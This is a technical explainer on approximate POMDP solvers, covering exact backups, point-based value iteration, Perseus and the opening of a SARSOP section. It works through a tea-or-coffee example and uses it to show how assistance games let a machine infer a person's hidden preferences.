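# Approximate POMDP solvers (Perseus, SARSOP, POMCP) and their use in learning what people want

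## Planning under uncertainty, with a person's goal as the hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose a series of actions without seeing the full state of the world. The agent receives observations that carry information about the state, keeps a probability distribution over possible states, and picks the actions that do best on average under that distribution. The model comes from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explained it for readers in artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike.

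The hidden part of a POMDP's state can be a person's goal rather than a location. A kitchen robot may be able to detect every ingredient on the counter but not which meal its owner wants, and a desktop program may have access to the whole folder tree but no record of which file the user wants. Planning in a POMDP determines when the machine should ask, watch or act. Exact planning is feasible only for small problems, so people usually use approximate solvers. Perseus and SARSOP compute a plan in advance from a sample of probability distributions over possible states, while POMCP plans by simulation while the machine is running. All three approximate the same calculation, which is easier to follow in its exact form.

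### The model and the belief

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) the agent always sees which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A POMDP keeps the second assumption and drops the first. Written out, it is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
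- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- O is the set of observations, and Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

The agent's aim is to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible.

An assistant must serve a person either tea or coffee and doesn't know which the person prefers. The right drink earns 10, the wrong drink earns −20, and serving either one ends the episode. The assistant can also ask, which earns −1 and yields an answer that names the right drink 85% of the time. The two drinks start out equally likely to be the right one, and γ is 0.95. S has one state for each preference, tea or coffee, and an end state with no further reward. A has three actions, and O has two possible answers. The problem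 resembles the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues but has a smaller penalty for a wrong choice. In the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which earns −1 and is 85% accurate.

The agent's probability distribution over states is its belief, b. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

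b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the action has taken the world, the factor Z weighs each possibility by how well it accounts for the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the assistant the prediction step does nothing, because a question does not change what the person likes. Starting from 0.5, one answer of "tea" gives

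0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and a second "tea" gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.970. If the second answer is "coffee" instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The order of the answers makes no difference, only how far one drink leads the other.

Prediction matters a good deal when the hidden state can change. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After a second attempt to move east, again with no goal in sight, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736. However often the robot repeats this, some probability stays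 on every non-goal cell, since each move might have failed.

The current belief contains everything from past actions and observations that matters for the future, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action a at belief b is then the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so this average is the true expected reward, even though the agent may appear to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. Their explanation holds only if the model is correct, which is hard to achieve when modelling a person.

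### Plans as vectors

With one step left, a plan is a single action. With more steps left it is a first action together with a further plan for each observation that might follow: ask, and if the answer is "tea" serve tea, and if it is "coffee" serve coffee. This is a conditional plan. Its value depends on the true state, so the natural way to record it is as a list with one number per state, the α-vector. If the plan begins with action a and continues after observation o with a sub-plan whose vector is αₒ, then

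α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′)

With the tea state's value listed first, serving tea has the vector (10, −20) and serving coffee has (−20, 10). Asking once and then serving whatever the answer names has a value of −1 + 0.95 × (0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−20)) = 4.225 in the tea state and, by symmetry, the same value in the coffee state.

The agent does not see the state, but it can average over it. A plan's value at a belief is the dot product b · α, a straight line in the belief when there are two states and a flat plane when there are three. If p is the probability of tea, serving tea is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. Asking once and obeying the answer is worth 4.225 whatever p is. The best the agent can do at a belief is to follow whichever plan is highest there, so the optimal value over any fixed number of steps is

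V(b) = max over α in Γ of b · α

where Γ is the set of α-vectors. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines always bends upward, or in mathematical terms V is piecewise linear and convex. Kaelbling and colleagues give the intuition. In the middle of the belief space the agent is unsure and cannot choose its actions well, so it earns less. Near the corners, where one state is almost certain, it can pick the action that suits that state.

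With no limit on the number of steps, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. A finite set of vectors can approximate it as closely as needed, given a long enough finite horizon.

### The exact backup

Solving a POMDP exactly means building Γ up one step at a time. Each step is a backup, which computes values with t steps to go from values with t − 1 to go. Let τ(b, a, o) stand for the belief that Bayes' rule produces. Then

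Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₜ₋₁(τ(b, a, o)) ]

A computer cannot evaluate this at every belief, since there are infinitely many. But Vₜ₋₁ is a maximum over vectors, and when one substitutes that maximum, the factor P(o | b, a) cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. What remains is

Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ max over α in Γ of Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) α(s′) ]

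Everything inside is linear in b, so one can compute the new vectors without mentioning any particular belief. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, lay the computation out as follows. For every action a, observation o and old vector α, first form the projected vector

g(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) α(s′)

which is the discounted contribution of following α's plan if o is what comes back. There are |A| × |O| × |Γ| of these. Next, for each action, choose one projected vector per observation and add them all to the immediate reward R(·, a). Each such choice amounts to a complete conditional plan. Because the choice after one observation is free of the choice after any other, there are |Γ| × |Γ| × … × |Γ| combinations, with one factor per observation. Finally, pool the results over actions. The new set can therefore have as many as

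|A| × |Γ|^|O|

vectors. The number of observations sits in the exponent, and the output of one backup is the input of the next.

The number of plans grows quickly even in the tea-or-coffee problem, where the decision is between two drinks. There are three plans with one step to go. Each backup adds a step, which gives 3 × 3² = 27 plans for two steps, 3 × 27² = 2,187 for three, and 14,348,907 for four.

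Most of these plans are useless. Serving ends the episode, so all the plans that start by serving tea are equivalent, and a plan that asks and then serves the opposite of the answer is worse at every belief than one that serves what the person asked for. A solver can delete any vector that is not the highest at any belief, a step called pruning, and it uses a linear program to check each candidate. Only five of the 27 two-step plans survive: serve tea, serve coffee, ask and serve the drink named, and two plans that ask, serve if the answer matches the drink already believed more likely, and otherwise ask again. The next backup then produces 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187.

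Pruning helps, but Pineau and colleagues report that even with clever pruning, the number of vectors often seems to grow exponentially with the horizon. They call this the curse of history, to distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which more states make the space of beliefs larger. In their account, robots of the time could update a belief over a million states in real time, while exact planning broke down beyond a few dozen. The bottleneck was the complexity of the plans, since tracking the belief took comparatively little computation. POMDPs are also theoretically hard in the worst case. Approximate solvers differ mainly in which plans they never construct.

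### From watching a person to assisting one

In the example, a question reveals the person's preference, but most of what people do carries some evidence about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies how to extract that evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas IRL, as Ng and Russell defined it in 2000, takes measurements of somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward that person was optimising. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes that definition and points out that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some early algorithms chose one of them by a rule of thumb. A Bayesian version starts with a prior over rewards and updates it from the behaviour, which produces the kind of belief a POMDP planner needs.

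Bayesian updating requires the probability of each action under each possible reward. If the model assumes that people always take the best action, a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward. The common remedy is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value). A person with a large β nearly always takes the best action, and one with β = 0 acts at random. The 85% accuracy in the drinks example fits this form with β × Δ of about 1.73, where Δ is how much more the right answer is worth to the person than the wrong one.

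IRL alone does not specify what the machine should do. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) identify two of its implicit assumptions, that the machine only watches and that the person acts as an expert in isolation, without considering the machine's need to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that the person wants coffee. If the robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the person. Defining the robot's objective as the person's reward easily fixes this. A harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. The person would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and the robot might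 ask what a button does or try making coffee itself. IRL leaves out these interactions because it assumes that the robot passively observes expert behaviour.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The game has a set of world states x, which both can see; a set of actions for each player, written aᴴ for the person and aᴿ for the machine; a rule T(x, aᴴ, aᴿ, x′) for how the world changes; a set Θ of possible reward parameters; a reward R(x, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ); a starting distribution over x and θ; and a discount factor. At the start, θ is drawn and only the person sees it. At each step, both players act and see each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). "Assistance game" is a broader and more recent name, which *AssistanceZero*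 (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies both to CIRL and to an earlier model from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014).

The parameter θ can be anything that determines the reward. For Fern and colleagues it might be the dish a cook has in mind or the folder a user is heading for, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant it could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. Researchers have also varied which information only the person has. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated games in which the person sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper's algorithms are designed to keep the total reward close to what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

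### Fixing the person's policy

A two-player game is harder than a single-agent planning problem because each player's best policy depends on the other's. The problem becomes simpler if the person's behavior is specified in advance as a policy πᴴ, which gives the probability of each action in every situation for every θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the machine's best response to such a policy is the solution of a single-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP.

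The construction is short. The state of the POMDP is the pair (x, θ). The machine's actions are the POMDP's actions, and what the machine observes is the person's action, along with the visible x. The person has become part of the environment, like a corridor or a tiger. Malik and colleagues write the dynamics as

P((x′, θ), aᴴ | (x, θ), aᴿ) = T(x, aᴴ, aᴿ, x′) × πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ)

with probability zero for any transition that changes θ. Put this into Bayes' rule. The machine sees x and x′, and the factor T is the same for every θ, so it cancels. That leaves

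b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ)

which is Bayesian IRL, one action at a time. The update also shows where the machine's influence over its own learning lies. Nothing but the person's behaviour moves the belief, yet the machine's actions help to determine the situations in which the person behaves. A question puts the person in a situation where a person who wants tea and one who wants coffee are likely to do different things. So may an unfinished wall, or a pan left on the counter. (Fern and colleagues also allow the world's own dynamics to depend on the goal, in which case T stays in the formula and the world itself supplies evidence.)

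This problem differs in two ways from that of a robot lost in a corridor. The first is that θ is static. Fern and colleagues, whose hidden-goal MDP has this structure, describe it as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, that share the same visible states. Each episode takes place entirely in one of these MDPs, and the assistant cannot tell at the start which one it is. If it knew the goal, it would only have to solve an MDP. Because θ never changes, no prediction step makes the belief about it less certain between observations. It also means that a value of θ whose probability reaches zero stays at zero. If the person's true wish is missing from Θ, no amount of evidence will add it. Even with a static θ, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is for POMDPs in general.

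The other feature is that the machine earns the reward without observing it. In the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the assistant's policy depends on the history of states and both players' actions, which doesn't include rewards. If it did, a machine could serve tea and learn whether the person wanted it by checking whether it had earned 10 or −20. A real assistant sees the person's reaction instead, and has to use πᴴ to interpret it. The planner can still compute expected rewards, because it has the function R(x, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for every θ and can average over its belief.

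The reduction requires the person's policy to be fixed in advance. The policy need not be a good one, and Fern and colleagues say that theirs need not be optimal in any sense, but it cannot change in response to what the machine plans to do later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a person treated as part of the environment has no incentive to teach. A person who does react to the machine's plan requires a different reduction.

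### Solving the tea-or-coffee problem

The drinks example is already an assistance POMDP. The visible x is whether a drink has been served, θ is tea or coffee, and under πᴴ the person names the right drink 85% of the time when asked. All that matters about the answers is how many more times the person has named one drink than the other, so V₀, V₁ and V₂ denote the optimal values when that lead is zero, one and two. The corresponding beliefs in the favoured drink are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970.

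With a lead of two, serving is worth 30 × 0.970 − 20, or 9.09 with the unrounded belief. Asking again is worth at most −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, even if the next answer removed all uncertainty about the goal, so the assistant should serve and V₂ ≈ 9.09.

With a lead of one, serving is worth 30 × 0.85 − 20 = 5.5. If the assistant asks instead, the new answer agrees with the earlier lead with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and otherwise cancels it. With no lead, serving is worth −5, and any answer to a question creates a lead of one. If asking is right in both places, then

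V₁ = −1 + 0.95 × (0.745 × V₂ + 0.255 × V₀)

V₀ = −1 + 0.95 × V₁

The solution is V₀ ≈ 5.41 and V₁ ≈ 6.75. Both are higher than the value of serving immediately, which confirms the guess.

| Lead | Belief in the favoured drink | Value of serving now | Value of asking first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −5.00 | 5.41 | ask |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.50 | 6.75 | ask |
| 2 | 0.970 | 9.09 | 7.84 | serve |

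The best policy is to ask until one answer leads by two and then serve that drink. On average this takes about 2.7 questions, and the person gets the right drink 97% of the time. An assistant that stopped after a single answer would average 4.225. Kaelbling and colleagues find the same rule in the tiger problem, where the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they reduce the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rises to five. An agent following such a rule can keep a count while it runs instead of computing a belief.

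α-vectors also give these values. Writing the tea entry first, the vector for continuing the best policy from a lead of one for tea is (7.85, 0.52). Its dot product with the belief (0.85, 0.15) is 6.75, the value at that belief. The vector for the whole policy, starting with no lead, is (5.41, 5.41).

### Why the planner asks

The reward function in this example gives a positive reward for drinks, a penalty for questions, and nothing for learning. The planner still asks questions because the value function is convex over beliefs.

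Before the assistant asks, its belief in tea is 0.5. Afterwards the belief is either 0.85 or 0.15, with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5, as Bayes' rule guarantees for any observation. Asking helps only because the assistant can act differently after different answers. If it has to serve at 0.5, it expects −5. At 0.85 it can serve tea and at 0.15 it can serve coffee, and either way it expects 5.5. The value function captures this gain because it is a maximum over plans. If it were a straight line, the average value after asking would equal the value at 0.5, and asking would never be worthwhile.

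The planner therefore asks only questions whose answers could improve its plan. Suppose the assistant could also ask for the person's favourite colour, at a penalty of 1. The answer wouldn't change the value of any plan for serving drinks, so the planner would never ask. An agent given a bonus for reducing its uncertainty might well ask, and somebody would have to decide how large the bonus should be. Here the task's rewards determine how much an answer is worth. With a penalty of 1 per question, the assistant asks until one answer leads by two. If the penalty rises above about 1.77, it asks once and follows the answer, and above about 10.2 it guesses without asking.

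Kaelbling and colleagues consider it important that the POMDP approach does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. Stopping to ask a question delays the robot, and driving ahead may lead to a crash that reveals the corridor is a dead end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the corresponding point about assistance games, where a shared reward gives the machine a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, although neither learning nor teaching is an explicit objective.

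The planner has to look far enough ahead. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to the person wanting tea. Serving tea is worth 1, and with a single step to go a question is worth −1, so a planner that considers only the next reward serves at once, even though asking and then obeying the answer is worth 4.225. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. They argue that aiming for a highly rated single reply discourages the assistant from asking a clarifying question, whose benefit comes only in a later turn.

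All of these numbers depend on πᴴ. If the person names the right drink only 60% of the time, but the planner's model still assumes 85%, the assistant will keep asking until one answer leads by two and will again reach a belief of 0.970. It will be right only about 69% of the time, and the policy's value will be about −2.8 instead of the predicted 5.41. This error can't be detected from the assistant's belief, because under the planner's model a lead of two answers always gives 97%.

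## Perseus: improving a few sampled beliefs at a time

An exact backup produces plans for every possible belief, including many that the agent can never hold. The tea-or-coffee assistant starts at 0.5 and each answer shifts the lead by one, so its belief in tea can be 0.85, 0.970 or 0.995, but never 0.6, and computing a plan that is best only at 0.6 is wasted work. Point-based solvers avoid much of this waste by backing up only at a finite sample of beliefs. *A Survey of Point-Based POMDP Solvers* (Shani, Pineau and Kaplow) credits this idea with taking POMDP solvers from problems with about a dozen states to problems with many thousands.

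Perseus is a point-based solver that works on only a few of its sampled beliefs at a time. It modifies an earlier algorithm, point-based value iteration (PBVI). *Point-based value iteration* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) tested PBVI on three mazes and a game of robot laser tag.

### Backing up a single belief

PBVI works with a set B of beliefs and keeps at most one α-vector for each of them. To back up a belief b, it begins with the same projected vectors g as the exact method. At a single belief only the best combination of them matters, and the solver can find it by choosing separately for each observation. For every action a it computes

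αₐ = R(·, a) + Σₒ (the projected vector g for a and o with the highest b · g)

and it keeps whichever αₐ has the highest dot product with b. The result is still a full α-vector with an entry for every state, so it also gives the value of the same plan at every other belief.

Computing the projections takes time proportional to |S|² × |A| × |O| × |Γ|. Choosing among them for all the beliefs in B takes a further |S| × |A| × |O| × |Γ| × |B|. The time now grows linearly with the number of observations instead of exponentially, and because each backup produces at most |B| vectors, backups don't keep getting slower. In the laser-tag problem Tag, which has 870 states, a robot chases an opponent it cannot see. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2006) puts the output of one exact backup on Tag at more than 10²⁰ vectors before pruning, whereas PBVI's performance levelled off at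 about 250 beliefs.

PBVI alternates between backing up every belief in B and enlarging B. To enlarge it, the 2003 version takes each belief in B, simulates every action from it, and keeps the resulting belief farthest from those already in the set. This roughly doubles the set each time, and the user can stop whenever the plan seems good enough. The usual starting point is a single vector with the value R_min / (1 − γ) in every state, where R_min is the lowest reward in the problem. No policy can do worse than that, and leaving out a vector can only lower the maximum, so the solver's estimates never exceed the true optimal value.

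### How far off the values can be

The accuracy of PBVI depends on how densely B covers the beliefs. Let δ_B be the distance from B to the belief it covers worst, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Then after any number of backups the error, compared with exact backups over the same horizon, is at most

(R_max − R_min) × δ_B / (1 − γ)²

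The proof starts with the belief b′ where a single backup has the largest error. Let b be the nearest sampled belief, α the vector the solver kept there, and α′ the vector that an exact backup would have found for b′. The loss at b′ is at most α′ · b′ − α · b′. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, this is at most (α′ − α) · (b′ − b), which is bounded by the largest difference between the two vectors' entries multiplied by the distance between the two beliefs. All entries lie between R_min / (1 − γ) and R_max / (1 − γ), so the error from one backup is at most (R_max − R_min) × δ_B / (1 − γ). Each later backup shrinks the existing error by a factor of γ and adds a new one, and summing this series gives the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

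The same bound holds if one measures δ_B over reachable beliefs only, which is why PBVI gathers its sample by simulation, but it is still loose. In the drinks example, rewards run from −20 to 10 and γ is 0.95, so the bound is 12,000 × δ_B. Suppose B contains the end state and every lead from three for coffee to three for tea. The reachable beliefs farthest from B are those close to certainty, at a distance of about 0.011. The bound is therefore about 131, while the optimal starting value is 5.41. The bound is more useful for comparing candidate beliefs than for certifying a plan. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* uses it that way in a variant called greedy error reduction, which adds the beliefs expected to reduce the estimated error most.

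### One backup for many beliefs

Spaan and Vlassis (2005), in *Perseus*, describe an algorithm that they had first published in 2004. It uses PBVI's backup but changes how the solver collects beliefs and how many of them it backs up. At the outset a simulated agent takes random actions, beginning from the starting belief, and the solver stores the beliefs that it passes through. This set B then stays fixed. Starting from the same pessimistic vector as PBVI, Perseus runs a series of stages, each of which builds a new set of vectors from the old one:

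1. Begin with an empty new set, and list every belief in B as unfinished.
2. Pick an unfinished belief at random and back it up.
3. If the resulting vector gives this belief at least its old value, add the vector to the new set. Otherwise copy the belief's best old vector into the new set.
4. Cross off every belief whose value under the new set is at least as high as it was under the old set.
5. If any beliefs are still unfinished, go back to step 2. If none are, the stage ends.

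A stage ends only when every sampled belief has at least its old value, so the values at these beliefs never fall from one stage to the next. Step 3 ensures that each stage ends. Whether the solver adds a new vector or copies an old one, the belief it picked keeps at least its old value and comes off the list, so a stage needs at most |B| backups. Because every vector stays at or below the optimal value function, the values at the sampled beliefs must converge, though not necessarily to the optimum.

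A stage usually needs far fewer than |B| backups. An α-vector is a plan, and a plan that suits one belief tends to suit similar beliefs, so step 4 can cross off hundreds of beliefs after a single backup. In the early stages, one vector may improve the whole sample because the starting values are low. Near convergence, a backup in a region where values have nearly stopped changing returns almost the same vector as before. On Tag, Spaan and Vlassis ran Perseus with 10,000 beliefs and ended with 280 vectors. The time a backup takes is proportional to the number of vectors in the old set, so a small set also makes the next stage faster. Duplicate beliefs do no harm, since they only make the solver more likely to pick that belief.

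In exchange, the number of stages in Perseus doesn't reliably match the planning horizon. Plans extend n steps ahead after n rounds of PBVI, but generally fewer after n stages of Perseus, since the solver may have covered many beliefs with short plans.

### Two stages of the drinks problem

Suppose that random exploration has collected five beliefs in tea: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. The lowest reward is −20, so the initial vector assigns −20 / 0.05 = −400 to both the tea state and the coffee state. No reward follows the end state, and to keep the trace short its value is 0 from the beginning. (If it also started at −400, serving a drink would at first appear to cost hundreds, and Perseus would need many more stages to work that off.)

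The first stage happens to pick 0.97. Asking is worth −1 + 0.95 × (−400) = −381, serving coffee is worth −19.09 and serving tea is worth 9.09, so the backup returns the vector for serving tea, (10, −20). Serving tea is worth at least −20, even if the person certainly wants coffee, so the values at all five beliefs rise above −400 and the stage ends after one backup.

In the second stage, (10, −20) is the only old vector. Suppose the solver picks 0.15. Serving coffee is worth 5.5 there, and the old value was −15.5, so (−20, 10) enters the new set. The new vector also raises the value at 0.03. At 0.5 both drinks are worth −5, and since an equal value is enough for step 4, the solver crosses that belief off too. Only 0.85 and 0.97 remain. A backup at 0.85 returns (10, −20) again, which restores the old values of both.

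| Belief in tea | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial value | −400 | −400 | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| After stage 1 | −19.09 | −15.50 | −5.00 | 5.50 | 9.09 |
| After stage 2 | 9.09 | 5.50 | −5.00 | 5.50 | 9.09 |
| Optimal value | 9.09 | 6.75 | 5.41 | 6.75 | 9.09 |

Perseus has used three backups in two stages, where PBVI with the same sample would have used ten. It has also not yet considered a plan longer than one step. Asking becomes attractive only now that there is a suitable plan for either answer. If the third stage starts at 0.5, the backup finds the plan of asking once and obeying the answer, with the vector (4.225, 4.225). If it starts anywhere else, the value at 0.5 stays at −5, which counts as good enough, and the discovery has to wait for a later stage. A stopping rule that watched only for a stage without improvement could end the run too early.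 (In this problem 0.5 would be the most common belief in a real sample, since every episode starts there, and the solver would soon pick it.)

Later stages find that the assistant should also ask at 0.85 and 0.15. The best policy then needs five vectors, one for serving each drink and one for asking at each of the three middle beliefs. Five would still be enough for a sample of thousands of beliefs, because serving is best at every lead of two or more.

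### Results on the benchmarks

Spaan and Vlassis tested Perseus on four standard problems, each with five actions. Tiger-grid, Hallway and Hallway2 are mazes with 33, 57 and 89 states, where the agent senses nearby walls through noisy sensors. In Tag, the robot earns −1 for each move, 10 for tagging its opponent and −10 for trying to tag it in the wrong place. Spaan and Vlassis used 1,000 beliefs for each maze, averaged over ten runs and took their PBVI results from the 2003 paper. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* reports the results in the last column of the table below, which are for the later version of PBVI with greedy error reduction. Each cell gives the average discounted reward, the number of vectors and the planning time.

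| Problem | Perseus | PBVI (2003) | PBVI with greedy error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-grid | 2.34; 134; 104 s | 2.25; 470; 3,448 s | 2.27; 508; 397 s |
| Hallway | 0.51; 55; 35 s | 0.53; 86; 288 s | 0.51; 64; 19 s |
| Hallway2 | 0.35; 56; 10 s | 0.34; 95; 360 s | 0.37; 31; 6 s |
| Tag | −6.17; 280; 1,670 s | −9.18; 1,334; 180,880 s | −6.75; 203; 8,946 s |

Perseus was between 8 and 108 times as fast as the 2003 version of PBVI, and it also found a much better policy on Tag. The computers and software differed, so the times are only a rough guide, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a difference between half an hour and two days. Perseus loses most of this advantage against the later version of PBVI, which is faster on two of the mazes and reaches a similar reward on every problem. Both solvers do far better than QMDP, an approximation that takes little compute but assumes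 all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. QMDP scores −16.9 on Tag.

*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* also includes a more direct comparison, which used the Perseus authors' own code. A nursing robot had to find a patient on a map of a real building. PBVI with greedy error reduction and Perseus took about the same time to find their best policies and needed similar numbers of vectors. But PBVI had a much better policy after 100 seconds and used far less memory, because Perseus was storing 10,000 beliefs. Pineau and colleagues saw no significant speed-up when they tried random updates inside PBVI, and they suggest that its smaller belief sets may be the reason. Random updates may therefore help only with a large sample. Random order could also be improved on. *Prioritizing Point-Based POMDP Solvers*, by Shani, Brafman and Shimony, showed that the point-based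 algorithms of the time performed many backups they could have skipped with no loss of quality.

The rule against falling values also helps when there are too many actions to try them all. Perseus can back up a belief using a few random actions and keep the old vector if none of them improves the value. Trying 59 random actions gives a 95% chance of including one from the best 5%, however many actions there are. Spaan and Vlassis used this method for a robot that could move in any direction through an office. The method matched a version restricted to 16 fixed headings and beat versions with four and eight, although it needed more time. An assistant with thousands of possible questions could sample them in the same way, but if only one question in a thousand is informative, a question in the best 5% may still be worthless.

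### Beliefs that random exploration misses

The guarantee that values never fall covers only the sampled beliefs, and the choice of sample matters a great deal in the drinks problem. Suppose the sample contains only the starting belief, 0.5. Perseus then holds one vector at a time, either for serving tea or for serving coffee. The only plan available after asking serves the same drink whatever the person answers, so asking is worth −1 + 0.95 × (−5) = −5.75, while guessing is worth −5. Perseus therefore never finds the better plan of asking first, however many stages it runs.

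A sample of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 leads to a worse failure. Perseus first learns to ask at 0.5. It then learns to ask once more at 0.85 and serve tea if the answer is "tea", which raises the value there from 5.5 to 6.46. The vectors for serving tea or coffee immediately are then no longer the best at any sampled belief, so the solver drops them, and every remaining vector begins with a question. An assistant that looks up its best vector after each answer will therefore ask forever and earn −20, although the value function settles at a prediction of 5.14. The assistant should have served the drink at 0.97, but the copying rule only prevents the value from falling at sampled beliefs such as 0.85. Adding 0.97 and 0.03 to the sample solves the problem.

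In this example a sample of a thousand beliefs would almost certainly include them. An agent that chooses at random between asking and serving either drink reaches a lead of two in about one episode in twelve. The chances fall quickly when information is harder to reach. Suppose a household robot has five actions and can find out what its owner wants only by looking at the kitchen counter, which it reaches by taking ten particular steps in order. A random agent completes that sequence in about one of every ten million attempts (5¹⁰). Even if a new attempt started at each of 10,000 sampled beliefs, the chance of collecting at least one belief from beyond the tenth step would be about one in a thousand. Without such a belief, the solver could not reliably estimate the value of the trip to the kitchen, because it would have computed no plan for a robot that had already looked.

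Random sampling works better on most problems, since many routes lead to the same information, and 10,000 random beliefs were enough for Tag. But coverage still matters. In an earlier version of the patient-finding task, Pineau and colleagues found that a PBVI policy computed from 443 beliefs located the person in 40% of trials. In the run they illustrate, the robot searched part of a room and then stayed in a corner. A policy computed from more than 3,000 beliefs succeeded in 90% of trials. Beliefs drawn uniformly from the whole belief space, regardless of what the agent could reach, did not help at all on Tag, even with more than 4,000 of them.

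Spaan and Vlassis suggest collecting a new sample from time to time by following the latest policy, because an agent with a good policy visits only a small part of B. They did not test this, but SARSOP develops a related idea. Shani, Brafman and Shimony propose another remedy in *Forward Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*. Their algorithm moves towards rewards by following the solution of the underlying MDP, in which the state is visible. The drawback for an assistant is that the person's goal is already known in the underlying MDP, so there is never a reason to ask about it.

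### Perseus and what people want

An assistance POMDP is an ordinary POMDP, so Perseus can solve a small one without modification, as the drinks example shows. There is little evidence that researchers have used it this way. Spaan and Vlassis mention one related application, work by Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005) on task assistance for people with dementia, which they cite as an extension of Perseus to structured state spaces, where several variables together describe the state. That work applies Perseus to helping people, but the citation does not show that anyone has used Perseus itself to learn a reward parameter or elicit preferences. Malik and colleagues adapted a different point-based solver, PBVI, to assistance games.

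Applying Perseus to a hidden preference would be easier because θ never changes. Computing a projected vector normally requires a sum over every pair of states, but transitions between different values of θ have probability zero, so skipping them reduces the work by a factor of |Θ|. Collecting the beliefs would need more care, because the simulated person follows πᴴ in response to a machine that acts at random. For example, a cook whose assistant keeps moving the pans about may do little that distinguishes one recipe from another. A useful assistant would put the cook in different situations, and the sample might contain few of the beliefs that arise there.

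## SARSOP: sampling the beliefs that good policies reach

Perseus collects its beliefs by acting at random, so much of its sample can come from situations that a competent agent would never get into. SARSOP (Successive Approximations of the Reachable Space under Optimal Policies) aims to sample only the beliefs that arise when the agent acts well. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) introduced the algorithm in *SARSOP* and tested it on six robot tasks. Until the problem is solved, nobody knows which beliefs a good policy will reach, so SARSOP alternates between estimating which beliefs those are and using them to improve its policy. The better policy then improves the next estimate.

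### Three sets of beliefs

The belief space contains every probability distribution over the states. The reachable beliefs, R(b₀), are those that can arise from the starting belief b₀ under some sequence of actions and observations. The optimally reachable beliefs, R\*(b₀), are those that can arise from b₀ when the agent follows an optimal policy.

In the tea-or-coffee problem, a belief can be any number from 0 to 1, but the assistant can reach only one belief for each possible lead. An optimal assistant stops asking at a lead of two, so apart from the end state it holds only five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

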